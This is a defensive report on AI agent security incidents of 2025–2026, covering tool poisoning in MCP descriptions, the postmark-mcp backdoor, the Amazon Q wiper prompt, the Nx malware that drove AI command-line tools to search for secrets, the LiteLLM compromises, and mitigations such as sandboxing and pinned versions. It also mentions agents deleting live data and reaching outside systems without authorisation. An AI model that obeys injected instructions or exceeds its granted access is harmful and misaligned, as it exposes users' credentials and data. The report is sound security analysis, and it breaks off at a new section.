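A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits which files and networks a program can reach. When a command tries to open a file, the system checks the location against a list of permitted folders and returns an error if the folder is not on it. It applies the same restrictions to any program the command starts. A network rule can also refuse connections to unknown addresses. These restrictions still apply when a model has been deceived, however many times it repeats the request.

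A coding agent's sandbox has to let it change files in the project folder, which is where the Copilot attack began. The sandbox must therefore block the agent from changing any settings files in that folder that need protection, and the later flaws in Copilot and Cursor suggest that a complete list of these files is hard to make. A safer design would keep the settings that control approval somewhere the agent can never write.

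The sandbox also has to cover the editor. Marzouk recommends sandboxing the commands an agent runs, but in several of his attacks the agent only wrote a file, and the editor then fetched the address or ran the code. Williams, in *What 2025 taught us about AI agent security*, lists insufficient isolation between AI operations and sensitive resources as one of three recurring weaknesses in that year's coding and office agents. He heads a company that sells security products for agents, but Marzouk's findings support him on this point.

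Restricting files and networks would not have saved Lemkin's database, because his application needed a connection to it. Separate development and production databases protect live data by changing which database the agent connects to. According to Replit's documentation, the program finds its database through a named variable. That variable contains the development database's address in the agent's sessions and the production database's address in the published application. An agent that runs the same deletion command now deletes only test records.

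Developers often need to ask about live data, for example to investigate a customer's complaint. Replit lets its agent read production data through a read replica, an automatically updated copy that accepts no changes. The agent therefore cannot alter the original records through this route. Very recent changes may take a moment to appear in the copy.

The separation does not fully protect live data. Replit advises users to check that their project's stored secrets contain no other database connection, since the agent could use it to reach the data. The agent also writes the code of the published application, which has permission to change live data, so a faulty instruction in that code could delete customer records once the user publishes it. Users still need backups and a way to restore them without relying on the agent to say whether they exist.

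### An email that ran as code in Manus

Manus is a general-purpose agent that can work with a user's email and other accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a flaw in Manus that the security company Salt Labs disclosed in 2026. The researchers connected Manus to Gmail and sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus warned the user about it, but the researchers concluded that the agent had begun to follow the instruction and stopped only when a security mechanism detected the danger.

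They then disguised a small program inside an email. When Manus processed the email, apparently to decode and display it, it ran the program on the agent's server and warned the user only afterwards. Unlike the Copilot attack, this one did not require the agent to change a setting before it could run a command.

The test program was harmless, and TechRadar reports no theft. The damage from a real attack would depend on which files, credentials and networks the server could reach, and could extend to the user's connected accounts. TechRadar cites a 2026 Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

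Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it is now fixed. Rehberger's list from August 2025 includes an earlier flaw in Manus, which let an attack make the agent expose its code editor to the internet. Salt Labs concludes that inspecting prompts and model behaviour is necessary but not sufficient, and that protection must extend to what an agent does with its tools. Its test supports this, because Manus recognised the attack and gave a warning only after the code had run.

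In 2026, AI companies' own agents also reached external systems without authorisation during tests. Willison tags his posts on the subject "accidental cyberattacks".

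## Third-party tools and connectors: postmark-mcp and the Drift token theft

Adding a tool server to an agent means trusting its supplier. The server's code handles the user's data, and its tool descriptions can influence everything the agent does. The supplier can change both later through an update. Many servers also hold access tokens for the user's accounts. In the demonstration described earlier, GitHub's connector was legitimate software that a stranger's text misdirected. In other 2025 cases, the supplier was hostile or thieves broke into its systems.

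### An email server that copied outgoing mail

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. Its MCP server, published on GitHub, lets agents send messages through the service. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark copied the server's code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The first fifteen or so versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of outgoing mail to the developer's address. The security company Koi discovered the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the version that began the theft.

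The agent could not have noticed the hidden recipient. It sent the server a tool call with a recipient, a subject and a text, and the server's code added the extra address before passing the message to Postmark. The server's reply only confirmed that the message had been sent. A user who carefully approved every call would have missed the address too, because it never appeared in the call. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) classifies the attack as a backdoor in ordinary code, with no hostile prompt involved. The code Snyk printed adds the extra recipient to ordinary messages but not to messages built from a template, so Koi's statement that the server copied every email is slightly too broad.

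According to Snyk's timeline, the developer published version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, so the package was legitimate for about two days. Koi warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, which is possible but did not happen here. A long list of versions does not establish a long record of good behaviour, because a developer can publish many versions in an afternoon.

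Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gave a total of 1,643. The two figures are compatible, since the package was on npm for only about ten days. From the weekly figure Koi made what it called a guess at the damage:

- about 20% of the downloads were in active use, which it took to mean 300 organisations;
- each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day;
- the developer therefore received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

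The guess is probably too high, because npm's download counts include automated scanners, mirror sites and repeat installations by the same person, and some people downloaded the package before it became malicious. Koi did not name any organisation whose mail had been stolen.

When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail until users removed them. Postmark said that it had not developed or authorised the package and that its own service was unaffected. It also said that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, which means a user who searched for the server there would have found only the impostor. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

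### Instructions in a tool's description

A hostile supplier can make an agent carry out an attack without malicious code by putting instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the full description, but the application usually shows the user only a shortened version. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, named this tool poisoning.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in Cursor with a tool described as adding two numbers. The description included instructions for the model to first read two private files and pass their contents in a third input. One file held credentials for the user's other tool servers, and the other held a key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the stolen key.

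In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. They now claimed in the adding tool's description that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone, it used the trusted server's tool to send the message to the attacker instead. The agent never called the malicious tool, so the session record would have shown only a call to the trusted one, with the wrong recipient among its details.

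Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change its descriptions after the user has approved it. The company did not say how often its attacks worked.

### How often models obey a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks through poisoned tool descriptions succeed. The researchers collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each test they added one poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tool it called and with what inputs. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned tool's description. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

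Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.1% for a mid-sized Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched off. Attacks worked best when they changed one detail of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email (46.7%). Attacks that tried to add an action before an ordinary task worked less well (26.7%), perhaps because an added action is further from what the user asked for.

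Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability is strong. Attacks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded in 58.5% of cases with reasoning on and 23.7% with it off. The evidence on model size is mixed, since with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter one. A low attack success rate also doesn't show that a model recognised the danger. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the tool description, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

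The benchmark may understate the risk. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers counted as a failure because it was less stealthy. But the attacker runs that tool, and in Invariant Labs' first experiment the stolen files were sent out through such a call. The benchmark may also overstate the risk, because it recorded what models tried to do without completing the theft, and the models it tested are now old.

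Wang and colleagues also took hostile instructions that an earlier benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. These succeeded in 0.1% of cases against a model that followed 41.8% of the instructions written specifically for descriptions. A tool result arrives in the middle of a task, so a bare command can take effect at once. The model reads a description before the task begins, as one entry in a long list, so an instruction there has to specify when it applies and give a plausible reason. This makes poisoned descriptions harder to write by hand, but *MCP-ITP* (2026) presents a framework that generates them automatically.

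A model's susceptibility matters less if the application around it intervenes. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four poisoned tools in seven applications in November 2025. The tools were designed to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a program from the internet. Of the 28 combinations, they rated 16 safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor was rated unsafe in all four tests, one of which used a tool for adding numbers that was nearly identical to one Invariant Labs had published seven months earlier.

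Huang and colleagues' test can't establish their claim that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because Cursor ran with its default mix of models while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three applications, the model's refusal blocked the theft of files. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions before giving them to the model, and the MCP specification doesn't require them to. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every input in their approval dialogs, but the user had to scroll sideways to see a long one.

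### The tokens stolen from Drift

The largest theft of 2025 involving an AI agent's connections used stolen access tokens and required no hostile text. Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. To save those conversations as sales leads, each customer gave Drift an access token for its account at Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases. Drift therefore held tokens that gave access to the data of hundreds of companies.

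Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to investigate. Mandiant found that intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruders then reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from one Salesforce account after another. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

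Google's threat researchers concluded that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, because they searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. Support cases often contain these because customers paste them in when asking for help. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in the data taken from its account. It replaced them all and reported no sign that anyone had used them. Google later found that the intruders had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen.

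Google estimated that the Drift token theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Some may not have lost data, but several large security companies, including Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, confirmed that they had. The demonstrations against Copilot, GitHub's connector and Cursor exposed only test data. postmark-mcp caused real harm, but its extent is unknown beyond Koi's guess.

Drift's language model played no part in the theft, so resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it. The same thing could have happened to any service that stores tokens for its customers' accounts. Companies that sell agents accumulate these tokens because an agent is more useful the more accounts it can reach. A company that spent its whole security budget for agents on detecting hostile prompts would have been unprepared for this theft, the attack that did the most documented damage. Demonstrations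 with no victims still matter because they can reveal serious flaws, which vendors often repair before anyone exploits them.

### What registries, signatures and pinned versions can do

The usual proposed defenses come from ordinary software security. A registry with verified publishers confirms who is behind a listing. A digital signature lets the user's software check who released a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Pinning keeps a tool at its current version until someone accepts a change. A person or a program can also review the full text of a tool's description before the model reads it.

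| Remedy | Code | Later updates | Descriptions | Tokens held by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified registry | Shows who published it | Little protection | Shows whose they are | None |
| Signing | Shows who released it | Blocks updates from anyone else | Reveals tampering, if the signature covers them | None |
| Pinned version | None at first installation | Blocks them until accepted | Blocks later changes | None |
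| Review of descriptions | None | Helps if repeated each time | Catches obvious instructions | None |

The MCP project opened a preview of an official registry on 8 September 2025, a week before postmark-mcp appeared. The registry ties a server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls. A user who installed only servers listed under Postmark's own domain would have avoided the fake. However, the registry check verifies who the publisher is, not whether they are honest. The developer could have registered the same code under his own name, signed every version including the malicious one, and passed both the registry and signature checks.

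Pinning version 1.0.15 or earlier would have protected users, but only those who installed the package within its first two days could have done this. Anyone who installed it later would have pinned a malicious version. A waiting period would have worked better. A rule against installing anything less than two weeks old would have kept the package out, because Koi's automated scanning flagged it and it was gone by 25 September. Both rules also delay fixes. A user who had pinned an older version of GitHub's connector, for example, would have kept the faults in its lockdown mode.

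Invariant Labs recommends pinning the description too, by storing a hash of its text and checking the text against it each time. This would reveal any change made after approval. But when a supplier runs the server on its own computers, the user has no copy of the code to pin, so the supplier can change what a tool does without changing its description.

Reviewing the descriptions would probably have caught the adding tool, since a calculator has no reason to mention private keys. Huang and colleagues recommend scanning tools automatically before an application accepts them, and Wang and colleagues suggest removing suspicious commands from the text. Legitimate descriptions also contain commands, such as an instruction to call one tool before another, so a strict scanner would damage some of them. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found signs of tool poisoning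 in 5.5%. At that rate, a directory of the 18,000 servers they say existed after MCP's first year would have about 1,000 to examine.

None of these remedies protects a token that a supplier already holds, but the customer can give the token fewer permissions, make it expire sooner or restrict where it works. Okta, which sells login systems, reported that an attempt to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. The restriction worked without Okta knowing that the token had been stolen from Salesloft. It is harder to apply to a tool server on an employee's laptop, whose internet address changes.

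### Malicious skills and unannounced commands

In 2026 the same problems appeared in marketplaces for skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in January, had a marketplace called ClawHub where almost anyone could publish skills. In February, the company that had found postmark-mcp reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it had examined, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. Many were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions for the user to install another program first. On Apple computers, that program was malware designed to collect passwords.

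If users followed the instructions themselves, these skills did not have to deceive the model. They are also harder to screen than tool descriptions. An instruction to run a program is suspicious in a calculator's description, but skills consist of instructions, and many legitimate ones require the user to install something. OpenClaw's developers responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, scan published skills. They acknowledged that scanning would not catch everything, particularly a carefully worded prompt injection.

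Updates also remained a weak point. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent add-on that was harmless at installation gained commands through an update, and the agent's software ran them without asking the user again or consulting the model. The attack achieved its full effect in 77.0% of 1,000 runs and worked at least sometimes in all seven products tested. Three scanning methods combined missed 47.5% of the malicious add-ons. The runs began after the user had installed the add-on and received the update, so the 77.0% does not measure how many people an attacker could persuade to install one.

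### Two tools with the same name

The fake Postmark server deceived people choosing a package. When an agent is connected to several servers, the model makes a similar choice each time it picks a tool. MCP requires tool names to be unique within one server but not across servers, and it does not require applications to verify which supplier a tool belongs to.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured what happens when a hostile server imitates an honest one. The honest server offered a tool that fetches and stores a dataset. The researchers varied the name, description and accepted inputs of the hostile server's tool, but its description contained no hostile instructions. They ran 50 trials of each combination on five models.

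| What the attacker's tool had in common with the real one | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name, description and suitable inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Suitable inputs and a description claiming official approval, under a different name | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

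*Share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool.*

A copied name alone was almost harmless, and so was a copied description if the tool did not accept the right inputs. When the attacker's tool copied both and accepted the right inputs, three of the models chose it every time. Random choice between two indistinguishable tools would have given about 50%, so something else in the set-up, perhaps the order of the list or a small difference in the inputs, probably influenced the choice. The experiment covered a single task with one honest server, so the percentages show that models can confuse the tools, but not how often this happens in practice.

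Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user which tool to use in the other 94% of trials with the full imitation. When the attacker's description also claimed official approval, it chose the attacker's tool in 26% of trials and asked in 74%. Asking is safer than guessing, but the user then has to choose between two tools with the same name and description, with little more information than the model had. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that applications tie every tool to a supplier whose identity the application has verified.

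## Compromised developer software: Amazon Q and Nx

The postmark-mcp server stole mail with ordinary code and gave the agent no hostile instructions. In the summer of 2025, attackers put malicious code into software that developers already trusted and used it to instruct AI agents on the developers' computers. The attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Q, failed because of an error in the code. The attack on the build tool Nx exposed thousands of passwords and keys, though the agents contributed little to the theft.

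In both attacks, the instructions were meant to reach the agent as if its user had typed them. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would therefore detect no mismatch.

### How an outsider's change got into Amazon Q

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers Amazon Q Developer as a free extension for Visual Studio Code. Its source code is in a public GitHub repository. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that a hacker using the alias lkmanka58 added unapproved code to the project on 13 July 2025.

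The hacker told reporters that this had taken only a pull request, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. AWS later explained that a pull request was enough because its CodeBuild service built proposed changes automatically. Building a change can mean running code that a stranger wrote, and the build environment held an access token for the repository in memory. AWS (2025) found that the attacker had extracted the token this way, along with one for another AWS project.

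The token also had more permissions than the build needed. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the attacker used the token to commit code directly to the repository, so no one at Amazon had to approve the change. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which AWS distributed to users.

### A wiper that did not work

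The added code was meant to pass a prompt to Q's command-line tool, an agent that can run commands. The prompt was an instruction to return the computer to a near-factory state by deleting its files, and to delete the user's cloud resources too. TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* reports that the agent was to delete the cloud resources with AWS's own command-line tool. This could have done more damage than deleting the files, because a developer's credentials may control servers and data that a whole company depends on. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software-security guidance, later used the case as an example of tool misuse.

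AWS says a syntax error prevented the malicious code from executing. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says the code executed on users' machines but its payload failed because of a typo. These accounts could both be true if the extension started the added code and the error was in the part that called the agent. SC Media reported that the hacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning, to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. The code can't show whether the error was deliberate, because an accidental one would look the same.

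The extension had nearly one million installations across all versions. AWS's bulletins do not give the number of computers that received 1.84.0, and no computer is known to have lost data. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an entry in an incident database, describes nearly a million users as exposed and credits "safeguards" with preventing damage. AWS attributes the lack of damage only to the syntax error, which was not a safeguard. Even without the error, the attack would have worked only where the command-line tool was installed and the model followed the injected instructions.

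AWS revoked the stolen credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to stop using existing copies. On 23 July, AWS described the incident as an attempted change that had not affected end users, but by 25 July it had revised its bulletin to acknowledge that it had distributed the code. Kevin McLaughlin of The Information wrote that if the hacker had wanted to test whether Amazon would own up, AWS had failed.

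AWS also made it harder to read tokens from CodeBuild's memory, but warned that code in a build can still reach anything the build environment can. It advised customers not to build strangers' changes automatically. Wiz later demonstrated a related weakness in the filter that decided whose changes to AWS's own repositories CodeBuild would build. In a 2026 bulletin, AWS said it had audited all its open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

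### How the attacker got Nx's publishing token

Developers use Nx to build and test large software projects, and they install it from npm about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm. Like the attack on Amazon Q, this one began with a pull request to a public repository.

Nx's GitHub automation checked the title of every pull request, Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the company's own account. It inserted the title into a command without first making the text safe, so any commands in the title also ran. This is the same kind of fault as SQL injection, and programmers can fix it just as completely.

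The check ran with the project's permissions instead of the stranger's, and those permissions included changing the code. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, but had not changed existing ones such as Nx's. The attacker used the write access to create a branch, a separate line of changes, containing an altered script, and then started Nx's publishing process on that branch. The process held the token for releasing packages on npm, and the script sent it to the attacker.

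Nx's maintainers wrote in their advisory, reproduced by OSV, that they already knew a pull request title could run commands but did not see how this could expose secrets, because the title check had none. They withdrew the check, but the attacker opened a pull request against an outdated branch that still contained it, according to *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack*.

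### Secrets published in the victims' own accounts

The malicious packages were online for four hours according to Strumpflohner, and just over five according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025). When a developer installed one, npm ran a script in the package. The script collected access tokens and other secrets from the computer, and started any AI command-line tools it recognised to search for more secrets. It then created a public repository with the developer's GitHub login and uploaded the secrets there.

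By publishing the secrets on GitHub, the attacker avoided running a server that investigators could trace. This also let anyone else read the secrets, because the script had only encoded them in an easily reversed form. GitHub took the repositories offline, but they had been public long enough for people to copy them.

On 28 August, someone used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), by GitGuardian, which searches for leaked credentials, give different counts.

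| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of the malicious packages | More than 1,700 users with leaked secrets | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| Secrets the packages leaked | More than 2,000 verified | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Private repositories made public afterwards | More than 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid ones | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

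The companies collected their data separately, and one user could have several repositories. The totals also leave out anyone who ran the malware on a computer where it could not upload its results. From 31 August, attackers used two more compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories that belonged to one organisation.

The exposure of private repositories was largely preventable. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories that listed them. GitHub cancelled most of them by the evening of 30 August, leaving about 5% valid. Many victims did not know they needed to act. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations directly, and the vast majority said they had not heard about the leak before.

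### How often the agents complied

The Nx malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started each one with options that turned off requests for approval, so the agent could work without the developer noticing. The prompt asked the agent only to search the disk for certain kinds of files and list their locations, which looks less harmful than a request to steal them. The malware's ordinary code then uploaded the listed files.

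Wiz found at least one of these AI tools on about half of the victims' machines, and GitGuardian found one on a third. GitGuardian counted 366 systems on which the malware targeted an AI tool, of which 95 (26%) produced the requested list. Wiz reports that the agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases.

Refusals explain only part of the failure rate. GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused, and some said they would not help to collect credentials. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, Amazon Q (which uses Claude models) behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because, by default, it could not work outside the project folder. Other attempts failed because the user had run out of credit, had not signed in or had never accepted Claude Code's option to skip approval. Many searches that did run covered only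 Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The attacker revised the prompt during the attack, and Wiz identified three versions. One presented the search as an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. The results therefore reflect one attacker's hurried prompts, run on installations they were poorly suited to. An attacker who tested the prompt on each product beforehand would probably have had more success.

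### What the agents added to the malware

In the Nx attack, the AI agents added little to what was stolen. The script's ordinary code had already collected most of the important secrets, including the GitHub tokens that exposed the private repositories. Wiz examined more than 20,000 files stolen from 225 users and found fewer than 100 different valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. It saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first prompt included instructions to find wallet files.

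A normal script could also have done the prompt's task. The first version listed folders to search and file names to look for, and a short program could have followed that list on every victim's computer, whether or not it had an AI tool. The agent ran with the same user permissions as the script that started it, so it gave the attacker no extra access. Amazon Q's wiper needed an agent even less, since ordinary commands can delete files and cloud resources. Using an agent added ways for the deletion to fail, though it suited a hacker who wanted to embarrass Amazon over its AI security.

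An attack can also spread widely without an agent. Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025) describes how criminals added malicious code to at least 18 npm packages, with a combined two billion downloads a week, on 8 September 2025. They had tricked a developer into logging in to a fake npm site, and their code redirected cryptocurrency payments without using AI.

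Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) calls the use of local agents a "foreboding escalation" because the attacker could use the problem-solving ability of tools already on the victim's machine. Kurmi describes the Nx attack as the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and data theft.

Wiz says that using an agent makes malware more flexible and may help it avoid detection because the method is unfamiliar, but also makes it less reliable. The Nx attacker could change what the agent searched for by editing a few sentences. A scanner that detects code for finding passwords might miss the same request in ordinary English. Developers also use the agent every day, so monitoring software may not flag it for reading many files.

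An agent could also recognise a password in a page of meeting notes, which a search for file names would miss. The Nx attackers mostly asked for file names and types, so they made little use of this ability. The attack doesn't show much evasion either, since the malicious packages stayed on npm for only hours. Okta's concern is a reasonable forecast, but the measured results from Nx suggest that the agents made little difference.

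### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

In March 2026, attackers targeted AI software to get at the credentials kept near it. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one interface. It often runs on systems that hold keys for several AI services. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

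FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in PyPI's logs. As with postmark-mcp, the download count does not equal the number of victims. FutureSearch puts the packages' availability at 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) similarly gives about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Some other accounts give about three hours.

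The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials without needing an AI agent. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used LiteLLM. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, AppOmni's head of security, Cory Michal, called the compromise one of the more serious recent incidents involving AI tools because it went beyond prompt injection or abuse of a model's behaviour.

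An error in the malware led to its discovery. The package crashed in the Cursor editor on the computer of FutureSearch's Callum McMahon, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. Each time Python started, the malware started another copy of it, until the computer ran out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Malware that used less memory might have stayed online much longer.

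Security researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. Endor Labs, quoted by ITPro, bases its attribution on matching infrastructure and methods. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* connects the attack to the group's earlier one on Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March, the group had replaced versions of Trivy's GitHub component with malicious code that stole credentials from build systems using it. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, and HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* says the attackers obtained LiteLLM's PyPI token this way.

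In its own notice, LiteLLM says it believes the compromise came through Trivy, but it does not name a group. The Trivy route is therefore better supported than the attackers' identity.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. A company's presence in the archive suggests that credentials or other data connected to it leaked, but not that anyone used them to break in.

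### An agent's token and the second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed packages, releases from a private repository and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Yet LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

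The company at first suspected that tokens had leaked through logs of Claude Code's responses, but replaced that explanation two days later. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the company's final analysis starts in May, when someone at LiteLLM put the master key to an experimental AI agent platform in a public repository. The team marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

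LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner so that the platform's agents could file pull requests. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to extract that token and gained owner-level access to every repository. The attacker then used this access to steal two engineers' tokens.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its publishing rule so that any two engineers could release an update. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The malicious version received about 49,000 downloads from PyPI in under two hours.

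The master key would have been much less useful if the token had been restricted to the repositories the agents worked on. The malware also looked for the login files of Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. According to The Vanguard USA, the attacker took only about four and a half hours to start testing stolen AWS credentials and checking which AI models each could access. Criminals do this to run AI services at the victim's expense.

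### Controls that would have stopped each attack

| Attack | What the publisher could have done | What users could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Given the build a read-only token, or not built strangers' changes automatically | Delayed the update |
| Nx, August 2025 | Treated pull request titles as plain text, and required a person to approve each release | Turned off installation scripts, or kept an older version |
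| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Fixed the exact version of Trivy, and kept the publishing token away from it | Fixed the exact version of LiteLLM |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Cancelled the exposed key, and restricted the agent platform's token | Fixed the exact version of LiteLLM |

Most of these controls limit what a stolen credential or a stranger's code can do. They were available before AI agents existed, and none of them involves the behaviour of a model.

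Nx has since adopted trusted publishing, in which the npm registry accepts a short-lived proof of identity from the project's build system instead of a stored token. This leaves no permanent token to steal. But the attacker could also start the publishing process, so trusted publishing alone might not have prevented the malicious release. Nx now also requires a person to approve each release with a second form of login.

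The form of that approval affects how easily an attacker can get past it. In the September attack on npm packages, the developer typed a one-time code into the fake site, and the criminals used it to log in. In October, LiteLLM's two-engineer rule failed because the attacker held both engineers' tokens. The earlier rule would have been harder to get past, because an attacker who steals a token does not also get the laptop.

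Signed records of where a package was built could have protected Nx's users. The malicious versions lacked the usual record, which is how Nx recognised that they had not come from its build system, but npm installs packages without such records. Checking signatures would not have helped against the malicious LiteLLM packages in October, because they came from the real release process and carried valid signatures.

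Users who had fixed exact versions were protected in March. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, specified its dependencies exactly and was unaffected. But FutureSearch found that 88% of 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. In October, the Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images. The attackers who compromised Trivy had also moved existing version labels to their own code. Users therefore have to record the file's hash, which changes if anyone alters the contents.

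A rule against installing releases less than a day old would have blocked the malicious Nx packages and both sets of LiteLLM packages. It might not have blocked the malicious Amazon Q release, because ten days passed between the hacker's change and AWS's first bulletin. Waiting also works only if someone else examines new releases in the meantime.

The controls built into agents would have helped less. Approval requests could not protect Nx's victims, because the malware turned them off. Gemini's restriction to the project folder stopped some searches, but the script that started Gemini could still read other files. A sandbox would have to enclose both the installation script and the agent, with the developer's tokens kept outside it. Strumpflohner recommends that developers avoid storing tokens as plain text on their computers.

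Using fewer outside packages also reduces the risk. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including one from the AI company Mistral for connecting to its models. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it used its own code to do so.

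## Public attack competitions: how often agents gave way

The researchers who attacked Copilot, GitHub's connector and Comet in 2025 showed that their methods could work, but they published no success rates. A company choosing an agent also needs to know how often attacks succeed. Government institutes and security companies tried to measure this, at first with fixed sets of tests and later by offering the public prizes for attacking AI models. The rates they published range from 0.2% to more than 90%, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests counted different things.

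### From 11% to 81% on the same model

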